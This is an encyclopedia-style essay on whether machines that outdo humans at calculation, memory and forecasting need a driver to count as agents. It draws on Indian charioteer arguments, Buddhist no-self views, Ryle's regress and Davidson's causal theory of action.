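# Whether machines that outperform humans at calculation, prediction and memory need a driver or controller to count as agents

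## What it means for a machine to need a driver

In philosophy, an agent is something that can act, rather than something that events merely happen to or in. People are the standard example, and philosophers of mind and action ask whether machines can be agents too. Machines now calculate, store information and make many kinds of prediction better than any person can, yet many people hesitate to say that a calculator or a weather model does anything on purpose. A common explanation is that such a machine lacks a driver, meaning somebody or something that directs it and whose purposes it serves. Philosophers disagree about what the driver would have to be, and some deny that an agent needs one.

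### What machines do better than people

The gap between machines and humans is widest in arithmetic. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that leads the November 2026 Top500 ranking, sustained 2.198 exaflops on the ranking's standard test, according to *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware). An exaflop is a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) calculations per second (Qazinform, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking*, 2026). A person doing one sum every second would need about 70 billion years, five times the age of the universe, to match one second of LineShine's work.

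The digits of pi are a convenient measure of storage and recall. The companies StorageReview and Micron computed 314 trillion of them on a single server and stored them there, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). Rajveer Meena set the human record in 2015 by reciting 70,000 decimal places from memory, blindfolded, in nearly ten hours, according to Guinness World Records' *most pi places memorised*. The server stored about 4.5 billion times as many digits.

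Machines' advantage over humans is less consistent in prediction. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, in the 2026 hurricane season up to 6 September, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by up to 30% at five days ahead. The model predicted storm strength only about as well as the human forecasters.

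The best machines now forecast politics, economics and world events about as well as the best people. In the summer of 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is far too small a lead to be statistically significant; in the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time, though Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" are harder for the bots.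 Experts whom the blogger Scott Alexander consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought bots were still worse at these than the top human forecasters.

The weather model does one narrow thing, but the forecasting bots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and which people also use for writing, programming and much else. This makes it harder than it used to be to reply that each of these machines does only one thing. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville argued that such models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He withdrew his doubts in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because language models had by then solved important open problems in mathematics. Language models also finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

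All of this shows competence, the ability to produce correct or successful results reliably, regardless of the mechanism. Philosophers disagree about how far competence is evidence of anything more.

### Six machines and three kinds of driver

The argument is easier to follow with particular machines in view, and these six differ in useful ways:

- A pocket calculator turns key presses into the answer to a sum by a fixed procedure.
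- A chess endgame table lists, for every position with seven or fewer pieces on the board, the result of perfect play and the moves that secure it, so that a program can play the ending without error by looking it up.
- AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks.
- A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of a room by wandering around it, then switches itself on and off as the dust comes and goes.
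- A driverless taxi takes a destination from its passenger and works out the route, the speed and the emergency braking without further instruction.
- A language model agent is a large language model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing a program, testing it and repairing the faults.

Someone who asks whether a machine needs a driver may be asking whether a person must operate it from outside. A calculator sits idle until somebody presses the keys, but a driverless taxi must act without step-by-step instructions. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) point out that such a taxi would be useless to the public if the rider had to specify every action on the way, and that it must avoid accidents in less time than it takes to consult a human controller. Weather models fall between the two. They produce their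 forecasts unaided, but specialists at the National Hurricane Center decide which models best capture a given storm and how to blend them, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

Or the question may be whether something inside the machine must direct it. An inner driver is a self, soul or other entity within a system that directs the system's parts but is not itself one of its workings. The taxi's route-planning software does not qualify, because it is one of the taxi's workings. Nobody has knowingly built an inner driver into any of the six machines. Whether people have one is disputed, so the taxi's lack of one counts against its being an agent only if people do have one.

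A third meaning is that the machine's goals must be its own. The taxi does worse by this standard because, although no one steers it, the passenger chose the destination and the engineers chose what counts as driving well. It therefore still has an outside driver, if that term covers anyone who operates, instructs or designs a machine and supplies its goals. Chai and Railton say that people also specify most of the goals of AI systems in general for now, and that the systems' freedom extends to forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports that Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre of McGill University treated this as the dividing line at a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers in May 2026. He argued that agency in the philosopher's sense includes pursuing one's own ends, and that AI systems pursue ends that others assign.

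It is unclear how much that distinction can establish. A human taxi driver also gets her destination from the passenger, and nobody concludes that she is not an agent. The natural reply is that she accepts the fare to serve further goals of her own, such as earning a living. But her biology and upbringing shaped those goals too. The philosopher Jeff Sebo made a related point at the same symposium when he warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whom outside influences also shape. If agency required goals with no outside source, nobody would be an agent. Views that require agents to have their own goals therefore need to explain when a goal with an outside source becomes one's own, and they differ mainly over that explanation.

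A machine could meet one of the three demands without meeting all three. It could run for years without an operator and still pursue only the goals its designers gave it. It could also, at least in principle, come to have goals of its own without containing a self or soul.

### Acting and merely happening

In the broad sense of the word, almost anything can "act", as when acid acts on metal or the moon acts on the tides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* instead uses a narrower sense that ties agency to intentional action, which is something the doer does on purpose, for a reason the doer has.

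Not everything an agent does is intentional. Suppose a woman comes home and turns on the light, which alerts a burglar she didn't know was there. She alerted the burglar, even though the only thing she did intentionally was turn on the light. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose work in the 1950s and 1960s shaped the modern debate, explained this by saying that a single event can have several descriptions. The event is an action if it is intentional under at least one of them, in this case "turning on the light". Other philosophers, following Alvin Goldman, count two actions and say that the intentional one generates the unintentional one. On both accounts, the unintentional action depends on an intentional one.

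For Anscombe and Davidson, to act intentionally is to act for a reason, which typically combines a goal with a view of how to reach it. A woman who flips a light switch, for example, wants to see and believes the switch will turn on the light. On the causal theory of action, the most influential account of how reasons relate to behaviour, her behaviour is intentional because these states cause it in the right way.

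Suppose a diner uses a pocket calculator to divide a bill of 84 between three people, and the display shows 28. The diner has split the bill on purpose. The calculator has also acted only if, under some description, it did something on purpose, for a reason that it had. If there is no such description, the appearance of the 28 is an event in the calculator and part of what the diner did. The calculator may still be better at arithmetic than the diner.

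When computer models swing from one run to the next, forecasters at the National Hurricane Center move a hurricane's official track only gradually. They know, Lowry writes, that this will make the track somewhat less accurate, but they accept that because evacuations are easier to plan around a steady forecast. The forecasters therefore have their own reason for keeping the track steady. The DeepMind model's early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell in September 2026 jumped about a good deal, although its track errors were by far the smallest. The data and the model's design can explain the jumps, but most people would find it strange to ask what the model hoped to achieve by them.

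Some philosophers reject the close tie between agency and reasons. Carl Ginet and E. J. Lowe, among others, hold that an agent can begin an action spontaneously, for no reason and without any prior intention, so agency comes from the power to initiate. Simple organisms pose a different problem, because they seem to act without representing anything to themselves. Philosophers can account for them by treating intentional agency as one important kind of agency and allowing for more basic kinds. Sebo does this by distinguishing three levels. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and a capacity to adapt. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds the ability to reflect on those beliefs and desires and revise them in the light of reasons. He would rather people asked which of these capacities a system has than whether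 it is "really" an agent.

### Agency, mind, consciousness and responsibility

"It is only a machine" can deny any of four things, and a machine might have some of them without the rest.

Having a mind is, roughly, having states such as beliefs and desires that represent how things are or how one would like them to be. Some of what happens in a mind is not action, as when a tune comes into one's head or a name suddenly returns. There may also be agency without much of a mind. Chai and Railton's example is the larva of a sponge, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself. They see little reason to deny that it has some claim to be an agent. Davidson, by contrast, thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which would mean that dogs and infants, as well as sponges, do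 not act intentionally.

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Whether agency requires consciousness is disputed. At the 2026 symposium, the AI ethicist Patricia Gautrin raised the question using David Chalmers's idea of a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly as a human does but feels nothing. If agency requires experience, a zombie that makes breakfast and catches the bus performs no actions. Functionalists, who define mental capacities by what they do in a system, can call the zombie an agent because it takes in information, weighs alternatives and decides.

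Moral responsibility requires more than agency and consciousness. A two-year-old who throws a cup on the floor is conscious and may well do it on purpose, but nobody blames a toddler as they would an adult. Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents because they care which of their desires move them, and many accounts of responsibility build on some such capacity. Even if a language model agent does act, it doesn't follow that anyone could justly blame it. Likewise, the fact that it would be absurd to punish a vacuum cleaner doesn't prove that it is not an agent.

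AI engineers mean much less by the word "agent". According to Cossette-Lefebvre, computer scientists use it for a system that performs goal-directed tasks with the help of external tools, reasoning processes and up-to-date information. Engineers can call a system an agent in this sense without supposing that it has a point of view or bears any responsibility, but he worried that the shared word leads people to suppose it anyway. Calling a system a "language model agent" leaves open whether it is an agent in the philosophical sense.

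Chai and Railton try to give the engineers' usage some structure by proposing seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the environment, having goals, attaching expected values to the available behaviours, choosing among them, planning over time, learning from unexpected results, and doing all this more or less without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch, which has one fixed response to one stimulus, has almost none of these. A robot vacuum cleaner has several to a modest extent, and they count it as a limited agent. AlphaFold, they observe, does not usually count as an agent, because it only predicts and categorises. By this measure the vacuum cleaner is closer to being an agent than AlphaFold, which suggests that agency and intellectual achievement are at least different scales. Someone who thinks that an agent must have a self, or feelings, will say that the vacuum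 cleaner is not an agent to any degree.

### Four positions

There are four main views in the dispute about what an agent needs. The first is that a self or soul must direct the machinery, whether the machinery is a computer or a human body. The second is that machines are tools, driven by the people who design, instruct and use them. Functionalists and their allies hold the third view, that the right internal organisation is enough for agency, with no further driver. Their opponents who emphasise biology hold the fourth, that only living or feeling things can act.

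## The view that a self or soul must direct the machinery

One of the most careful early arguments for an inner driver comes from Praśastapāda, a sixth-century Indian philosopher of the Vaiśeṣika school. Vaiśeṣika and Nyāya, the school it later merged with, both held that every person has a self (*ātman* in Sanskrit), which is a non-physical substance. Praśastapāda thought the self was too subtle for the senses to detect, but he argued that people can infer that it exists, much as they infer that somebody is driving a chariot.

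### The charioteer argument

Jha (1915), in *Padarthadharmasamgraha and Nyayakandali*, translated Praśastapāda's text along with a tenth-century commentary by Śrīdhara, who fills in many of the steps. As premises and conclusions, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. If a thing moves and holds still in ways suited to gaining what is good and avoiding what is bad, an intelligent agent is directing it. A chariot moves like this because a charioteer drives it.
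2. A living human body moves and holds still in such ways.
3. Therefore an intelligent agent directs the body.
4. This agent must be conscious, and neither the body, the senses nor the mind is conscious.
5. Therefore the agent is something else, namely the self.

The main reason to believe the first premise is that blind forces do not distinguish wanted objects from unwanted ones. Śrīdhara remarks that if something like the wind were propelling a person's attention, the attention would land on both. He also explains how Praśastapāda's wording excludes some obvious counterexamples. For instance, a corpse floating down a river moves and stops, but its movements do nothing to secure pleasure or avoid pain.

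Śrīdhara defends the fourth premise by ruling out the body, the senses and the mind in turn. A corpse still has a body but has no consciousness. If the body's material parts were each conscious, one body would contain many conscious beings, with nothing to coordinate them. The senses are only instruments, and a person who loses an eye still remembers what she saw with it. In this school, "mind" means a tiny unconscious organ that relays information between the senses and the self. It too is an instrument, and an instrument needs a user, as an axe needs a carpenter.

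Praśastapāda adds arguments from things the body does without planning. Air normally blows sideways, but in the body it moves up and down, as it does in bellows that someone is pumping. Eyelids open and shut regularly, like the parts of a puppet when a puppeteer works it. Wounds close and bones knit, like a damaged house that its owner repairs. The sight of a fruit can make the mouth water, although the eye perceives only colour and the tongue only taste. Praśastapāda concludes that a single perceiver must be using both senses, like someone looking through two windows.

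Sinha (2017), in *The Metaphysics of Self in Praśastapāda's Differential Naturalism*, reconstructs the case for crediting a self with healing a wound, even though nobody knows how to do this at will. On her reading, breathing and healing belong with deliberate action because all of them are reflexive, meaning that they act on the being that carries them out and serve its good. People sneeze in dusty air and keep their balance without thinking about it, and both responses protect them. Śrīdhara's distinction between agents and instruments fits this reading, since he holds that an instrument is used by something else, while an agent acts without being urged on by anything else. Matter has no good of its own to pursue, so it can only be an instrument. Sinha (2014), in *Self and agency*, had earlier stated the conclusion that such activities require a conscious owner.

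This argument is better than guessing that something directs the body because its motion is complicated. Physiologists now trace breathing to cells in the brainstem that respond to carbon dioxide in the blood, and healing to clotting and cell growth. A defender can accept this account of how the instruments work and still ask whose good they serve.

Plants are harder for this view to explain, because trees also grow and repair themselves, yet Śrīdhara denied that they have selves. He answered that God causes their growth. This preserves the principle that an intelligent agent causes every such process, but it also means that a thing can maintain itself without a self inside it. Anyone who accepts this about trees needs a further reason to deny it about human bodies.

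### Doer or witness

Believers in a self disagree about what it does. Nyāya philosophers list desire, aversion, volition, pleasure, pain and cognition as marks of the self. On their account, when a woman sees a ripe mango, she judges that it will please her, wants it and makes an effort, and the effort moves her hand by way of the mind. The self does all the judging, wanting and trying, and the moral consequences follow it into later lives.

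According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personhood in Classical Indian Philosophy*, Nyāya philosophers hold that desire, cognition and even effort arise in this self only when it is in contact with a mind and body. By itself, the self seems unable to start anything. Once it is liberated from rebirth and leaves the body for good, it loses consciousness, and one scholar likens its condition to a stone's. The entry concludes that the Nyāya philosophers should have identified the agent with the embodied person. It also objects, as Descartes did using the example of a sailor in a ship, that a person whose body hits a wall feels pain rather than just seeing the damage, as the driver of a vehicle would.

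The Sāṃkhya school gives the self far less to do. Its oldest surviving systematic text, the *Sāṃkhyakārikā*, dates from the fourth or fifth century and divides reality into spirit, which is pure consciousness, and nature. Nature includes much that English speakers would call mental, such as the intellect and the sense of being an "I". The commentator in Universal Theosophy's edition also uses a charioteer to argue that spirit exists. He says that horses pull a chariot properly only under a charioteer's control, and that the body likewise needs spirit. He adds that a bed implies a sleeper, because its parts are no use to one another, and that a body implies somebody whom it serves.

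Two verses later, however, spirit is an inactive witness. The commentator compares it to a wandering ascetic watching villagers plough. Nature does everything, including willing, and spirit only seems to act because the two are together, just as an innocent man arrested with thieves looks like a thief. In a better-known comparison, nature is a blind man carrying spirit, a lame man who can see, on his shoulders. This comparison fits awkwardly, since the lame man has to tell the blind man where to go, and giving directions is an action.

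Advaita Vedānta, a school that recognises only one ultimate reality, holds that the self is consciousness and nothing more, like a light that shows objects without changing them. In its view, the individual who has a family, makes plans and carries them out is part of an illusion that ignorance produces.

If nature does the deciding, a machine could decide and act without a self driving it. A language model agent that chose a repair for a faulty program and carried it out would be doing what the Sāṃkhya intellect does, lacking only a witness. A strict follower of the school might object that nature works for the sake of spirit and under its control, and that the intellect merely appears intelligent because of its contact with spirit. But the follower would then have to explain how something wholly inactive can control anything. The disagreement with Nyāya also shows that the demand for a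 self combines two needs, one for something to act and another for someone to be aware of the action.

### A computer scientist's soul

In October 2025 Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist known for his work on the limits of efficient computation, defended a similar view. He wrote that much of what the brain does is computational, including storing and retrieving memories, processing the senses, reasoning and learning. But he thought that something else, which he called a soul for want of a better name, combines with this computing power to give people self-awareness, agency, free will, emotions and desires. He did not believe that AI models had anything like this or ever would.

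Fortnow assigns reasoning to the machinery, as Sāṃkhya does, and desire and agency to the soul, as Nyāya does. On his view, no level of skill at arithmetic, recall or forecasting could be evidence that a machine is an agent, because he attributes those abilities to the part of a person that is like a computer.

Fortnow gives two reasons for this view. The first draws on Descartes, who found that he could not doubt his own existence while he was thinking. Fortnow argues that computation is a mathematical notion and mathematics lies outside the physical world, so nothing can reason from a computational object to its own existence. The second concerns needs. Babies sometimes cry because they need somebody to hold them, and Fortnow can imagine a computer that does the equivalent of crying but not one that has the need.

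The first consideration is weaker than it looks. An algorithm is abstract, but a computer running it is a physical object that uses electricity and gives off heat, just as a brain is a physical object whatever mathematics describes it. The example of the baby raises the harder question of what would make a need real and not just part of a program. A soul is one possible answer, but so is a living body that can starve or suffer, which requires no extra entity. Fortnow himself says he cannot prove he has a soul or explain how it interacts with the brain.

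### Nāgasena's chariot

Buddhists used a chariot to argue for the opposite conclusion. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an early Buddhist dialogue, a monk named Nāgasena tells a Greek king in north-west India that "Nāgasena" is only a name and does not refer to any person. The king asks who, then, wears the robes and keeps the vows. Nāgasena asks how the king travelled there, and the king replies that he came by chariot. Nāgasena asks whether the chariot is the pole, the axle, the wheels, all the parts together, or something over and above them, and the king says no to each. The king concludes that people use the word "chariot" because the parts are there, and Nāgasena replies that his own name works in the same way.

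A follower of Praśastapāda could object that Nāgasena has not addressed the driver, since a chariot needs somebody to drive it whether or not it is more than its parts. Vasubandhu, a Buddhist philosopher of the fourth or fifth century, explained action without a driver. Chadha and Nichols quote his account in *Self-Control without a Self*. A memory leads to interest, interest to consideration, consideration to an effort of will, and the effort to a surge of bodily energy that produces the action. "So, what does the self do here?" Vasubandhu asks. His point is that each stage is caused by the one before, which leaves nothing for a self to direct.

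Not everyone accepts that the stages together make an action. In *Confessions of a Deluded Westerner*, Brent argues that without a persisting self there are no intentional actions, and that Buddhists could then never reach enlightenment, which takes deliberate effort. Self-control is perhaps the hardest case for Vasubandhu's side, because someone who resists anger appears to be separate from the anger and to overrule it. Chadha and Nichols propose asking how the resistance happens instead of who resists, and they answer that one desire overcomes another. For a Buddhist, this counts as self-control when the desire that prevails accords with Buddhist values.

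Some psychologists thought they had evidence for an executive self. Roy Baumeister and colleagues asked people to do a task that took self-control, such as suppressing their reactions to a film or trying not to think about white bears, and then a second task, such as squeezing a handgrip or persisting with unsolvable anagrams. People did worse on the second task if the first had also required self-control. Baumeister inferred that both tasks drew on a limited supply of willpower belonging to an executive self. Veronika Job and colleagues later used slanted questionnaires to nudge some participants towards believing that willpower runs out and others towards believing that it does not. The first group did worse on the later task, which suggests that beliefs about willpower partly explain the effect Baumeister attributed to a draining supply. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the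 original effect.

Even if Baumeister were right, his results would do little to support belief in a soul. A faculty that tires with use and recovers with rest looks like another part of the mind's machinery, so it would not count as an inner driver.

### Goals in place of a director

Vasubandhu's chain of causes does little to explain why behaviour stays coherent over time, and a director was attractive because it seemed to explain this. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose explaining it through goals. They start from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under a concept because the things serve the same purpose. A thirsty person, for example, counts various objects as cups because they all hold water.

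Amir and colleagues model this mathematically. They define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations, such as a rat's turns in a maze and what it smells after each one. A way of behaving in a given environment makes some experiences more likely than others, which gives a probability distribution over experiences. A goal is a ranking of these distributions. If two distributions *P* and *Q* rank equally, written *P* ~ *Q*, they belong to the same "telic state" and the learner can ignore the difference between them.

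A person's goal affects which differences she needs to notice. If she only wants to reach the park, she can treat every route there as equivalent, but if she also wants coffee on the way, she needs to distinguish the routes that pass her favourite café from those that don't. Learning then means bringing the experiences her behaviour is likely to produce closer to those that fit her goal.

The model shows how behaviour can be organised around a goal without a separate controller that surveys the options. It does not show that there is no agent, and Amir and colleagues still use "agent" for whatever has the goal. In work with others, Amir goes further, drawing on the Buddhist denial of a self to replace the enduring agent with goals that are stable but can change. A critic like Brent can still ask what makes a set of goals belong to one agent rather than several. A Buddhist may reply that it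 is only how closely the goals and the behaviour they shape are connected.

Buddhists can hold that neither people nor machines have selves without concluding that AI systems are subjects. *Yogācāra Philosophy and Technology* (2026) draws on Yogācāra, a Buddhist school that analysed how the mind comes to grasp its own processes as "me" and "mine". The paper describes advanced AI as layered patterns of activation that can feed back on themselves without that kind of grasping. It therefore treats agency as distributed across networks of people and technology, and does not attribute an inner life to the machines.

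### The regress of inner directors

If a machine's intelligent behaviour requires an intelligent driver inside it, then that driver's intelligent behaviour requires another driver, and so on. Either the series never ends and the intelligence is never explained, or some driver in it is intelligent without a driver of its own. If one driver can be, the original machine might be too.

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known modern version of the argument against this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he mocked the idea of the mind as a "ghost in the machine". He rejected the belief that doing something intelligently means first thinking about how to do it and then carrying out the thought. On this theory, a chess player plays well because she consults the right maxims before she moves. But people can consult maxims well or badly. She might pick one that does not suit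 the position, or apply a good one stupidly. If she needs an earlier act of intelligent thinking to choose her maxim well, that act needs another before it, and so on, so she could never move. Ryle raised the same difficulty about acts of will. Suppose a movement is voluntary because an act of will causes it. If that act is itself voluntary, another act of will must precede it. If it is not, it is hard to see how it makes the movement voluntary.

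Ryle's argument allows for inner parts that do some of the work. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in *Brainstorms* (1978) that the regress stops if each inner part is simpler than the whole it helps to explain. In a driverless taxi, one component might pick out edges in a camera image, another might track moving objects and a third might compare the time that different routes take. None of them can drive, and each breaks down into still simpler operations, ending in on-off switches that take no intelligence to run. Christian List argues that people also consist of parts without minds. The regress does threaten a driver with the very abilities it was supposed to explain, because the driver's own abilities would still need explaining.

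Believers in a self can stop the regress at the self in two ways. The first draws on Śrīdhara's definition. Only instruments need something to set them going, and the self is not an instrument, so it needs no driver. Defenders of agent causation, the view that the agent itself causes the action and not only events or states in it, stop at much the same place. The second reply is that the self is conscious by nature. It needs nothing behind it to make it aware, just as a lamp that lights up the furniture needs no second lamp to make it visible.

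The two replies are difficult to combine within any one of these Indian systems. Advaita and Sāṃkhya philosophers think the self is conscious by nature but does not act. Vaiśeṣika philosophers think the self acts, but Sinha notes that, in their view, it is conscious only while it has a body, so consciousness is not essential to it. A modern defender can consistently say that the self is both essentially conscious and a source of action, and the regress does not refute this position.

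Consciousness does not explain competence. A beginner at chess is as conscious as a grandmaster, so the grandmaster's better moves must come from something else, such as memory, training and search. A defender can reply that the self was only meant to explain whose action it is, not why the action is skilful. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the first premise of the charioteer argument, that skilful steering is the sign of a conscious director.

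### When the chariot drives itself

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes the chariot in Praśastapāda's argument as moving along a road while avoiding potholes, people and other vehicles. The argument's first premise is that an intelligent agent directs anything that moves this way. A driverless taxi moves this way too, so it is a counterexample if the premise means that the agent must be on board and steering.

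Śrīdhara's qualifications do little to exclude the taxi. It does not drift like a corpse in a current, and it tells harmful things from useful ones, which he thought the wind could never do. He could insist that only movements of a living body count, but that would also exclude the chariot, his own example of the rule.

A defender might credit the taxi's good driving to people outside its machinery, the engineers and the passenger. In Lion's Roar's *Who Wrote This?*, a Buddhist essayist describes riding in such a car as delegating the wheel to AI, which suggests that the human purpose remains even after the human stops driving. Śrīdhara argues the same way about trees, with God in place of the engineers. On this reading, the premise claims only that purposeful motion has an intelligent source somewhere. Applied to the human body, it would support at most a designer, not a self inside the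 body that directs it. Natural selection also offers an explanation of how bodies came to seek food and avoid injury without any intelligent source.

The defender can instead limit the premise to things that pursue their own good. The taxi brakes before a wall, but arguably nothing is good or bad for the taxi itself, because it cannot enjoy a smooth journey or suffer in a crash. Śrīdhara did identify the desirable with pleasure and the undesirable with pain. But the argument was supposed to begin with motion that anyone can observe. If an observer must already know that a thing feels pleasure and pain before inferring a self from its movements, the movements are almost irrelevant and the dispute is about whether the thing can feel.

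Buddhist logicians challenged the argument that breathing proves the presence of a self. Eltschinger and Ratié, in *Dharmakīrti Against the Pudgala*, explain Dharmakīrti's view that we can show one thing causes another only by observing that the effect appears with the cause and does not appear without it. Since nobody can perceive the self, nobody can make this comparison, and breathing cannot prove that a self is present. Later Buddhists added that an eternal, unchanging self would be a complete cause of breathing at every moment, so it should produce all of a person's breaths at once.

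Suppose that one car in a hundred on a city's roads is driverless, and that cars with and without drivers avoid potholes equally well. A pedestrian who sees a car swerve round a pothole can be 99% confident that a person is driving it, but she could have been just as confident before it swerved, because her confidence comes only from knowing how many cars have drivers. Nobody has a corresponding count of bodies with and without selves.

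Corpses, which Śrīdhara might cite as bodies that selves have left, have also lost their circulation and brain activity, so we can't tell from them which loss made the difference. A believer has better evidence in her own experience of being the one who sees, wants and tries. Śrīdhara also appealed to this experience when he argued that the word "I" must refer to something other than the body. The experience may give her a reason to believe in her own self, though a Buddhist will say that she is mistaking a series of mental events for their owner. But she can't use it to tell, by watching a machine steer, whether the machine has a self too.

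## Whether an action caused by beliefs and desires still needs an agent

Vasubandhu explained action by a chain of mental events with no self to direct them. For reasons unrelated to Buddhism, many philosophers now accept the causal theory of action, which also explains action by mental states and events. Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in 1963, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* it may be the most widely accepted account of intentional action. If it is correct, people act without any inner driver, and a machine's lack of one is no reason to deny that it acts.

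### How a reason causes an action

In an example from *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, Mary slides open her office window because she wants some fresh air. Her reason combines a goal with a belief, like that of the woman who flips a light switch. Davidson counted any favourable attitude as the first part of a reason, including a sense of duty or a passing whim. The attitude and the belief together rationalise her action, meaning they show what there was to be said for it from her point of view. They needn't make the action sensible. Davidson imagined a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint who never thinks it worth doing, even when he gives in.

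Davidson's more controversial claim was that these states cause the action. Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that giving a person's reason makes her behaviour intelligible without identifying its cause, much as one might explain a chess move by its place in the game. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason to do something and yet do it for a different reason. In the encyclopedia's example, Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he believes he can get either at Gus the Barber. If he goes only for the haircut, both desires make the trip intelligible, but only the desire for a haircut explains it. Davidson thought the difference must be that this desire caused him to go.

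Opponents have tried to draw this distinction without mentioning causes. They point out that Larry would still have gone if Gus had run out of soda, but would have stayed at home if his hair had been short. Causal theorists ask what makes these claims true, and the obvious answer is that one desire was producing his behaviour and the other wasn't. Opponents reply that explanation by purposes is basic and doesn't rest on causes. This position is consistent, but it doesn't explain what makes the claims about Larry true, and the causal theory does.

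The philosopher A. I. Melden raised a different objection. He argued that causes and effects must be logically independent, whereas a desire to signal a turn is by its nature connected with signalling a turn. Davidson answered that the connection lies in how people describe the two events. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate things, and one does cause the other.

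The theory also doesn't need a law of nature that links wanting air to opening windows. Davidson imagined a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causing a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events on page 5 with events on page 13, since the relevant laws describe the same events in other terms. Likewise, the laws behind Mary's action may describe it only in terms of neurons or chemistry. So an engineer who explains a computer's output entirely by voltages hasn't shown whether the computer had reasons.

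Later philosophers added intention as a further step. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that desires don't settle what a person will do. A man can want clean teeth for months, and know that this means going to the dentist, before he forms an intention to go. Davidson came to agree that intentions are distinct from beliefs and desires. In the version that David Velleman called the standard story, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the body to move. On this theory, Mary's opening the window consists in these states moving her arm in the right way.

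### The climber who loses his grip

Davidson himself showed why beliefs and desires must cause an action "in the right way". In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slacken and the other man falls. His desire and belief would rationalise letting go, and they caused his grip to loosen, yet he neither decided to let go nor did so on purpose.

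Requiring that the climber also want to loosen his hold doesn't help, because that desire could unnerve him too. An intention could do the same. He might decide to let go in one minute and be so appalled at himself that he drops the rope at once.

Alfred Mele proposes that the intention must immediately cause the movement, with no attack of nerves in between. But nerve signals and muscle contractions come between intention and movement in every ordinary action, so this proposal needs a way to distinguish acceptable intermediate steps from unacceptable ones. Other philosophers require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. If the rope had been sticky, a climber who meant to drop his companion would have opened his hands wider, while the nervous climber's hands would have slackened just the same. Harry Frankfurt looked for the difference in what happens during the movement. In his example,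 a driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and do nothing, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to intervene.

Sensitivity is probably the most informative of these conditions, but it is not quite enough. A neuroscientist could read a man's intention to raise his arm and then raise it for him by stimulating his muscles, adjusting for any obstacles. The movement would be sensitive to circumstances, but the neuroscientist would have raised the arm. The theory needs a further rule to exclude causal chains that run through someone else's decisions.

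In other cases, a person does act but brings about the intended result by a fluke. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. He fired on purpose, but most people would hesitate to say he killed his enemy on purpose, because events didn't follow his plan. Few plans go exactly as intended, however, and nobody has a precise rule for how much deviation is too much.

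Davidson despaired of ever spelling out the right way for beliefs and desires to cause an action. He did not think this refuted the theory, and it doesn't, because people can recognise that a rock broke a window without being able to state the law that covers the case. But without that account, the theory isn't a ready-made test for agency. The proposed repairs all describe a kind of control that doesn't seem to need an inner driver. A driverless taxi, for example, brakes earlier on a wet road and keeps correcting its steering as it turns. Whether the taxi has beliefs and desires is a separate question, but if it did, they could cause its movements in something like the right way.

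### How the agent disappears

Some philosophers think the causal theory would fail even if someone perfectly defined the right way for beliefs and desires to cause an action, because it describes events inside a person and leaves out the person who acts. This is the disappearing agent problem. Melden gave an early version in 1961, when he wrote that if desires cause what a person does, the person is "a helpless victim of all that occurs in and to him". Davidson thought this rested on the mistaken assumption that every cause needs a causer. A bridge can collapse because of a structural defect without anybody causing it to, and he saw no reason why a desire should need somebody to operate it.

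Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, sets out the objection as an argument. Suppose you reach for a cup and it ends up in your hand. One could say that you caused this, or that your wanting the cup did, or that neurons firing in your motor cortex did. The objection then needs two premises:

1. Whenever someone acts, that person causes the result.
2. If a person causes a result, then no event or state inside her causes it.

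Together the premises rule out the causal theory. Himmelreich suggests that the weak point is the second premise, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman rejected in 1970. A physicist can describe a car crash by the forces involved, and a witness can describe it by saying that the driver thought the road was clear, without the two descriptions competing. Similarly, you and your desire might both cause the cup to be in your hand, at different levels of description. Himmelreich reports that some readers found this use of levels implausible and others found it too obvious to publish.

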